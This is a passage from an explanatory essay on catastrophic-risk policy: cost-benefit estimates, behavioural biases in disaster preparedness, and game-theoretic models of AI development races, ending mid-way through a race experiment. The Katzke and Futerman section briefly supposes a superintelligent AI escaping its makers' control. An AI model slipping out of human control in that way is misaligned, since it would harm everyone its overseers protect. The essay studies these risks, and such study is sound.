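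The two views can still lead to the same choice about a particular launch. Without the rival in the earlier launch example, the best wait in Bostrom's model would be just under a year, even if only people now alive count. With the rival, waiting a year still cuts the risk from 10% to 5.5%. Even if the delay loses as much as 2.5% of the value, people now alive can expect 0.945 × 0.975 = 92.1% of the value with a year's wait, compared with 90% from launching now. Launching now is therefore worse for both present and future people.

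### Would ordinary cost-benefit analysis be enough?

Governments already put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether to pay for safer roads or cleaner air. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 10% for one from AI. Spread evenly over the century, these give Americans an average risk of about 1% of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

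Shulman and Thornley propose a set of US measures that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

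The least certain number is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not derive from data. If only living Americans count, the measures would still break even at about 0.08 points. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio is above 20.

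The pandemic measures can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the expected cost of the measures.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. In most of the cases Jones examined, the best level is at least 1% of GDP, even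 if future generations are given no weight. The main exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective spending. These results are compatible with Jones's earlier finding that a large risk can be worth taking, because a gamble worth taking is even better if people can make it safer at a reasonable cost.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use cost-benefit analysis instead of a standard based on the value of all future lives. If preventing extinction mattered overwhelmingly, a government could justify heavy taxes and deep cuts to medical care for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters would not accept that. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley think this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the standard based on all future lives. It would leave out some projects that mainly help later generations,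 such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, unless present voters chose to pay for them.

Readers who give little weight to later generations therefore still have reason to want more spending on prevention. If Shulman and Thornley's estimates are roughly right, governments spend too little to protect even living citizens, by the standard they already use for road safety. Indifference to later generations cannot fully explain this underspending, though people's tendency to neglect very large losses might.

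## Why do people misjudge rare and distant disasters?

People often fail to protect themselves from disasters even when their own homes and lives are at risk, so indifference to others cannot be the whole explanation. *The Ostrich Paradox* (Meyer and Kunreuther, 2017) attributes this failure to six biases. Myopia is planning over too short a period, amnesia is forgetting past disasters too quickly, and optimism is underestimating the chance of a loss. Inertia is keeping to the status quo when the benefits of a change are uncertain, simplification is considering only a few of the relevant facts, and herding is copying other people. Meyer and Kunreuther also built a planning tool, the behavioural risk audit, around these biases. Most of their examples are floods and hurricanes, which happen often enough for researchers to see how people respond.

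### Short horizons and short memories

A flood barrier costs money now and may do nothing visible for decades, so people who focus on the near future undervalue it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in about 3,100 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The party gained votes where the government spent more on relief after disasters. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on its vote, although each dollar prevented an estimated $7 of damage in a single later election cycle and about $15 in total. The government spent roughly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

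The $15 is an average over past projects, so the next project might return less. The voting pattern also need not come from myopia. Relief mostly goes to particular households as payments, while preparedness mainly pays for public goods, and nobody can see the damage that a barrier prevented.

The best evidence for amnesia comes from flood insurance. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) tracked insurance in US communities over 18 years and 643 flood disasters. After a flood, the share of people with insurance rose by up to 9%, then fell steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable. Premiums hardly changed after a flood, so price does not explain the jump. Most communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have taught people very little. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who took 50 years of floods into account, their beliefs did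 not spike and then quickly decline in this way.

The decline may come from people moving as well as from forgetting. Residents who remember a flood may leave, and newcomers may know nothing about it. Gallagher could not see which households dropped their policies, but insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the cause. A town can therefore lose knowledge of a disaster even if nobody there forgets it, and the same could happen in a ministry or company with high staff turnover.

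Some people remember a disaster but still discount the risk of another. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Meyer described a shopping centre on the Mississippi coast that Hurricane Katrina had destroyed. It had stood on the site of a condominium complex where 23 people died in a hurricane in 1969. The landowner knew this, but had thought the risk was small because so many years had passed without a storm. After Katrina, he was thinking of selling the land and hoped to see condominiums there again.

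### Low odds and partial attention

Optimists may know that a disaster is possible and still treat it as something that happens to others. *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events* (Kunreuther and Meyer, 2020) describes one way this happens, which is that people ignore the consequences of a disaster when its probability is below the level at which they start to worry. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, but an owner who thinks about one year at a time may never worry. Meyer told Wharton Magazine that excessive optimism is the most fundamental of the six biases.

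Galveston, Texas, shows that better warnings may not be enough. In 1900 a hurricane killed more than 8,000 people there after the local weather office had issued no urgent warning. When Hurricane Ike threatened the same coast in 2008, forecasters tracked it for more than a week. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *6 Reasons We Aren't Prepared for Disasters*, an extract adapted from Meyer and Kunreuther's book, many people in low-lying areas ignored warnings that they could die if they stayed. The storm killed about 100 people, and only 39% of the homeowners who suffered flood losses had flood insurance. The insurance figure is weak evidence of optimism. Gallagher notes that most homeowners paid premiums 30–40% above their expected losses, so someone who could afford the loss might sensibly decline insurance. Ignoring a warning of death is harder to justify, though earlier false alarms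 may have played a part.

Inertia may have left part of the same coast unprotected. Galveston built a 17-foot seawall after the storm of 1900, but the resort communities on the nearby Bolivar Peninsula never built one, and Ike destroyed them almost completely. In Meyer's account, a town may accept that it needs protection but put off the work each year because one more year seems to change little. Another possible explanation is that a wall would have cost more than it was worth to a few resorts.

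People who simplify a risk may prepare for the wrong thing or stop preparing too soon. Someone who thinks of hurricanes mainly as wind may overlook the flooding. Meyer also describes a "single-action bias", in which people who receive a list of 60 precautions carry out one, such as making arrangements for the dog, and feel they have dealt with the problem. Gallagher's data show people overlooking relevant facts. News of floods led people elsewhere in the same television market to buy insurance, at about a third of the rate in the flooded communities. They responded just as strongly when the flooded community had a very different flood history from their own. In the flooded communities, insurance purchases rose as much after less costly floods as after more costly ones.

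The evidence for herding is weaker. Meyer and Kunreuther describe homeowners who decide whether to insure based on what their friends and neighbours do. If people also copied neighbouring towns, insurance take-up should rise most in the places closest to a flood. Gallagher found that distance made no difference within a television market, so news coverage probably mattered more than imitation between towns. Neighbours within a town might still copy each other, but we cannot tell from data on whole communities.

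### How bad would extinction be?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to study how people judge human extinction. A large majority of participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and one that kills everyone as the worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying.

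Four times as many people die in the first step as in the second. But humanity could recover from the first step, while the second also destroys everything that later generations would have had. Schubert and colleagues therefore counted people as finding extinction *uniquely bad* if they thought the second step was worse than the first. They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

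| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths, which are more vivid when the victims are human, and overlook the lost future.

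Most people's answer to the plain question is not necessarily a mistake. Anyone who thinks that only people now alive count should find the first difference greater, and some philosophers would agree. But someone with a settled view of that kind would not change their answer after being reminded that extinction leaves humanity without a future, since the original question already implied it. The reminder more than doubled the share in both countries, so many participants had probably not thought about the future at all. Some may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The zebra version contained no such hint, and it also raised the share in both countries.

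Most people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause found extinction uniquely bad even without the reminder. Of the 28 who answered the question without it and gave the expected ranking, 24 held this view. This small group had already chosen the cause, so the result cannot show whether the belief led them to it or came afterwards.

### Large numbers and small differences

*Scope neglect* is the tendency for people's concern to grow far more slowly than the number of lives at stake. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested a way to counter it in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% in a randomly chosen group that first answered the same question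 about a risk to everyone in a city of one million.

Thinking about the city seems to have made the size of the larger loss clearer, but both answers are still very high. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.0125% chance of extinction means as many expected deaths as the certain destruction of the city. The lower median is 760 times that chance. Priorities can also reasonably depend on how much anyone can do about a risk, but such a high threshold is hard to justify without giving very little weight to scale.

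The lower threshold also had no practical effect. Participants rated whether resources should go to extinction risks or to each of five other issues, such as healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 strongly favours preventing extinction. The average rating was 0.54 without the question about the city and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, a short lesson in expected value changed neither participants' thresholds nor their priorities.

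Optimism does not explain these priorities. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5% and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, while a survey of experts had found a median of 6%. But the median chance at which participants would make preventing extinction the highest priority was 30% for Americans and 40% for Chinese participants. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. In a separate survey, Americans ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, below homelessness and law and order but above transport and car crashes. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people may think relieving present suffering comes first. The survey answers alone do not show whether the rankings reflect that view or scope neglect.

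### Are leaders and experts any better?

Most of these participants were members of the public, who do not decide whether to build a weapon or launch a technology. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both the public and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared the effect of each experimental change on the two groups. Only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12%, showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. This suggests that findings about the public often apply to leaders too.

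A reanalysis weakens that conclusion. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) confirmed the main result but found that most of the experiments had no clear effect on anyone. If a treatment changes nobody's mind, elites and the public will look alike whether or not they think alike. After removing 23 unsuitable comparisons, Guntermann and Lenz found a significant effect on the public in 28 of the remaining 139, and on elites in 30. The two groups differed significantly in 43% of the cases where the public responded and 63% of those where elites did. These percentages probably exaggerate the gap, because selecting cases where one group responded strongly also selects cases where chance inflated its response. Without treatment, the groups did give similar answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across the questions.

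*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) provides more direct evidence. In this study, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. Although the officials worked on such matters for a living, they were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys. The surveys mostly covered current facts, and the officials answered quickly, so the results reflect their intuitions rather than the quality of formal intelligence reports.

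The officials were also especially prone to believe things that were false. Statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 percentage points, while those they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, an error of 33 points. This could help to explain why governments sometimes overestimate an enemy, as American officials did in the late 1950s when they feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. An official who asks whether a rival is preparing to attack may become too sure that it is.

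But the same tendency could make a government underestimate a rival. An official who considers whether an attack would succeed may become too sure of victory, and both sides in a war are sometimes overconfident. The survey is therefore a reason to guard against both false alarms and false hopes, but it does not show that officials usually exaggerate their rivals' hostility or strength.

### From individual errors to government decisions

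A bias found in a laboratory or a survey may not explain a particular government decision, because officials work in organisations that can correct individual errors or make them worse. When David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, they found systematic underconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites this result alongside evidence that groups can suppress dissent and push members towards more extreme views. It also cites the US invasion of Iraq. Before the invasion, senior officials made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country. This looks like overconfidence, but we cannot tell from one case whether better-calibrated officials would have chosen differently.

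It is also unclear whose error keeps preparedness spending low. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), people who oppose such spending mostly lack information about its advantages, rather than experience of disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, attributes more of the error to politicians. Voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators were more willing to pay for relief than for preparedness. If legislators have misread their voters, showing them polls of what voters want might change their decisions.

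Healy and Malhotra's election findings suggest that voters may favour preparedness when a pollster asks about it, but reward only relief when they vote. If so, even a politician who judged the risk of floods perfectly would have more to gain from spending the money after a flood than before it.

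## Why would rivals who see the danger still race?

Rivals can judge a danger correctly and still race, as the two developers do in the launch example. That example has only two options and one fixed risk, but economists and philosophers have built fuller models in which the rivals choose how much risk to take. Most of these models are about AI, but they would apply to any dangerous technology that greatly benefits whoever gets it first.

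### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

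A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This can happen because a team may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All n teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

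The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se, and the expected benefit is ε × se/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity, e, to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A high µ also makes the race safer, because capability then decides most of the result and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When µ is close to 0, the teams take almost no precautions.

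In this derivation, adding a team doesn't change how much each team gains by cutting corners, but it lowers the risk each team creates by doing so, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose AI fails.

### Does the number of rivals matter?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that adding competitors increases the danger. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety.

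Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach artificial general intelligence. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out of the race, so it may as well try to win. This may partly explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. The article adds that when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can improve safety, so limits on computing power could sometimes backfire.

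In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of players. Each player in the model decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the contest, but a catastrophe destroys everyone if any player goes past an unknown limit. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players are equally loose. How loose depends only on the player that cares most about winning.

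With N players, the gain from being slightly less cautious than the others is proportional to (N − 1)/N². This is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a little extra strength is less likely to decide a contest with more players. The expected harm from the extra risk shrinks more slowly, since a catastrophe kills the losers too. By Polborn's formula, two is the most dangerous number of players whenever the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe.

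The two results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can, so a team that will probably lose can ignore most of the danger from its own shortcuts. In Polborn's model, a player's shortcuts endanger it whether it wins or loses. Polborn also assumes that the same unknown limit applies to everyone, so extra players do not add separate chances of an accident. If developers instead make independent mistakes, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, each additional developer adds risk.

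All three models imply that a single developer would be safer than two competing ones. That is an argument for merging projects, but none of the models includes the danger of leaving so much power with one developer.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

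or total safety if this is more than 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win, so they seldom pay for it.

If every team knows every capability, the result depends on Δ, the gap between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must choose a safety level below s − Δ to overtake it, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gives up if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, that is, if s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses Δ/e, or total safety if the gap is larger than e. With e = 0.5 and a narrow gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster.

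Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following risks for two teams.

| | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and e. If they know only their own, a disaster is likely only when all of them are weak. If they know everyone's, it is likely when the top two are close. As µ grows, the chance that all teams are weak falls faster than the chance of a close race, so knowing everyone's capability becomes more dangerous.

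This also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. If µ is 4, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

The model assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), luck also plays a part. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

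1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning if m is 6 and a 99.8% chance if m is 60. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of victory.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races between bitter enemies. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6. Public knowledge is safer in less decisive races. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

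They use the space race to illustrate the danger of close rivals. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to make the American satellite programme a priority again, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. The example fits the model but cannot test it, because they chose it as an illustration.

### When rivals can respond

In these models each side chooses once, so nobody can react to what the others have done. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any time, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is how capable a system people can handle safely, and it rises at a constant speed g, which is below full speed.

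There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. When the more advanced firm goes above it, both firms face the same *hazard rate*, the chance per year of a disaster if none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate of β.

Firms that start level at the threshold can race, meaning that both go at full speed forever, or pace, meaning that both advance only as fast as safety does. Suppose that the hazard rate is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. If both firms slow down to speed g, each loses the benefit of its own faster progress but is spared the harm from its rival's. Its profits therefore grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β), while the hazard λ disappears. If a leading firm slows down against a rival that will race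 whatever happens, it loses the full (1 − g)α. Comparing these losses with λ gives three cases:

| Hazard rate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Suppose that α is 0.3 a year, β is 0.2 and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 15% a year. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%, because the firms would give up less by slowing down to match it.

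High danger can keep firms from racing because a disaster would end the profits of the firm that caused it. Each firm has its own reason to stay at the threshold, and knows that its rival does too. In the middle range of danger, each firm also needs to expect the other to hold back. One way to create that expectation is for both firms to adopt a strategy of holding back until either one races, and then racing forever.

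In the first case, both firms earn more by racing than they would by pacing together, so they are not trapped. The danger to everyone else is an externality. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster, so firms that also cared about other people's losses would pace in more cases. In the other two cases, firms may still race if they are already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Rivals are therefore more likely to pace if they start early.

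Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys what it has built, after a delay of L years. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. In the example, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about one year if the hazard rate is 6%, and almost six years if it is 10%. If the hazard rate is above 15%, they can sustain pacing with any delay, because slowing down is a firm's better choice even when its rival races.

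*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If the firms observe each other precisely, every equilibrium ends with both stopping, although each would prefer to stop second. If they see only very noisy signals of each other's actions, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time to follow. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster.

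These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, but the games are different. In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns what its rival is doing while it can still respond. The rival knows this, so it has less reason to cheat.

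So whether openness is dangerous depends on what it reveals and when. Inspectors' reports that both sides are keeping to an agreed speed can support restraint, while news that a rival is weeks from a decisive breakthrough could start a final sprint. AI companies release new systems several times a year, so their rivals have many chances to respond. But if the last stage of the race were very fast, it might be over before anyone could react, and the 2013 model would then be the better guide.

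### Racing because the other side will

One argument for racing is that even an enormous danger should make no difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two rivals who could each deploy an AI worth V at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is not, both sides lose D. The side that does not deploy gets a share S of the benefits.

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

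Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − 2S)πV − I, so leading is better than following whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

The cost of a disaster (D) doesn't affect whether a side prefers to lead, because each side bears it whoever deploys. Suppose that the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AI is 90% likely to be safe, deploying it costs 9, and a disaster costs each side 300. A side prefers to lead if the AI is worth more than 10, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the AI is worth more than 43. If the AI is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 30, so both sides hurry to deploy something they expect to harm them. Tan calls the range of values between 10 and 43 the *suicide region*. If a disaster cost each side 3,000, the region would extend from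 10 to 343.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch its missiles can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so the horror of nuclear war discourages striking first. In the race Tan describes, a side that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

The danger can speed up a race. A side that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*. It equals D(π₁ − π₂), where D is the loss from a disaster, π₁ is the chance that the side's own AI is safe, and π₂ is the chance that its rival's is. If the chances are 90% and 80% and the loss is 300, the premium is 30. Such a side becomes more eager to go first as its fear of disaster grows. If both sides believe their own AI is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

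The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one side does not deploy, the other will. Tan states this openly and treats the race as already under way. The launch example shows how much depends on this assumption. If D is each developer's loss from a disaster, the expected values for one developer are as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 59.4 − 0.01D | 18 − 0.1D |
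| **Developer launches** | 90 − 0.1D | 54 − 0.1D |

If the rival launches, D cancels, and launching is better by 36 however terrible a disaster would be. If the rival waits, D does not cancel, because launching would create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Waiting is then better if D is more than 340. Tan's argument is therefore strong against one side holding back alone, but it does not rule out both sides holding back together.

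### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

When D is 300, the launch example is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 340 it becomes a *trust dilemma*, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Each side then prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. The payoffs below are from the paper, but with the 0 and the 2 swapped, because the printed order contradicts the paper's own definition.

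| Trust dilemma | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Raising the reward for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Race** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the second table, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back is worthless unless something changes the payoffs or the sides will face the same choice again. The first table has two Nash equilibria, and in one of them both sides hold back. Neither side would gain by breaking away from that equilibrium, so an agreement needs no punishments, only enough confidence on each side that the other will comply.

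How confident each side must be that the other will hold back depends on the payoffs. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better once q is above 11%. In the launch example, the developer needs to be 87% sure that its rival will hold back if a disaster means a loss of 400, and 38% sure if it means a loss of 1,000. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis works even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. They are right about the type of game, but states with only a mild preference may need almost perfect verification to hold back.

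Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons to prefer that nobody races. Supporters of a race usually argue that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that saw this coming might attack first. An AI that could defeat any army would also be exceptionally dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such a lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controllable system could let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own country's democracy.

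A state that sees the danger might still choose to build a system it could lose control of. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, but that there is a 20% chance China will build a system if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, building is the smaller risk. Holding back becomes the smaller risk if inspections can bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

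### Which dilemma is a real race?

The answer depends on how likely a disaster is and how it compares with the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a simple test. Let winning be worth W, let a disaster cost D, and let p be the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. Building while the other side holds back is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when

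p > W/(W + D)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a trust dilemma once the risk of disaster is above 10%. If the disaster is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 50%. How bad it is to lose affects how much trust each side needs, because it determines what a side that holds back alone can expect, but it doesn't change the threshold.

Other models have similar thresholds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first. In the game that people played for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two rivals with fixed strategies can both develop safely in equilibrium only if the maximum risk is above about 52%.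 Above 92%, this is the only equilibrium. These percentages follow from the payoffs the researchers chose, so they do not apply directly to real companies.

The LessWrong post says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk from AI at 10% or more. If they also think that a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should see the race as a trust dilemma. But they may not value the outcomes that way. A commenter noted that someone who expects superintelligence to stop them dying of ageing might value winning very highly. Such a person could prefer to build at a risk far above 10%, even if the other side stopped.

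The two sides may also disagree about the risk. Suppose that for each side, winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and a disaster is worth −9W. The true risk of disaster is 15%, but one side thinks it is 5%. That side will build whether or not its rival does. The other side estimates the risk correctly, but it expects its rival to build, so it builds too. If each is equally likely to win, each has an expected value of −1.35W, when both could have had 0 by holding back. Better information about the risk would turn the race into a trust dilemma for both sides.

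Rivals can also agree about the risk and still misidentify the game. If they are in a trust dilemma but believe it is a prisoner's dilemma, they may not even try to negotiate or arrange inspections. With the payoffs in the tables, each gets 1 instead of 10. Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a trust dilemma is less harmful in the tables, where a side that holds back gets 0 instead of 1. It could be far worse in reality if losing the race meant losing the country's independence.

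Real races probably lie between these models. Rivals can see some of each other's progress and respond to it, but they hide the rest, and nobody has measured the hazard rate or what each side would gain by winning. With this uncertainty, each side can assume that the other will race whatever happens. A side that acts on this assumption gives its rival good reason to race, even if the assumption was false at first.

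## How do people behave in experimental races?

Models of racing assume that each side works out its best response to the other. Experiments can test whether people do this when real money is at stake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, paired people recruited online and asked each to act as a company racing a competitor for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 players.

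In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each round after that. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

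Winners then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

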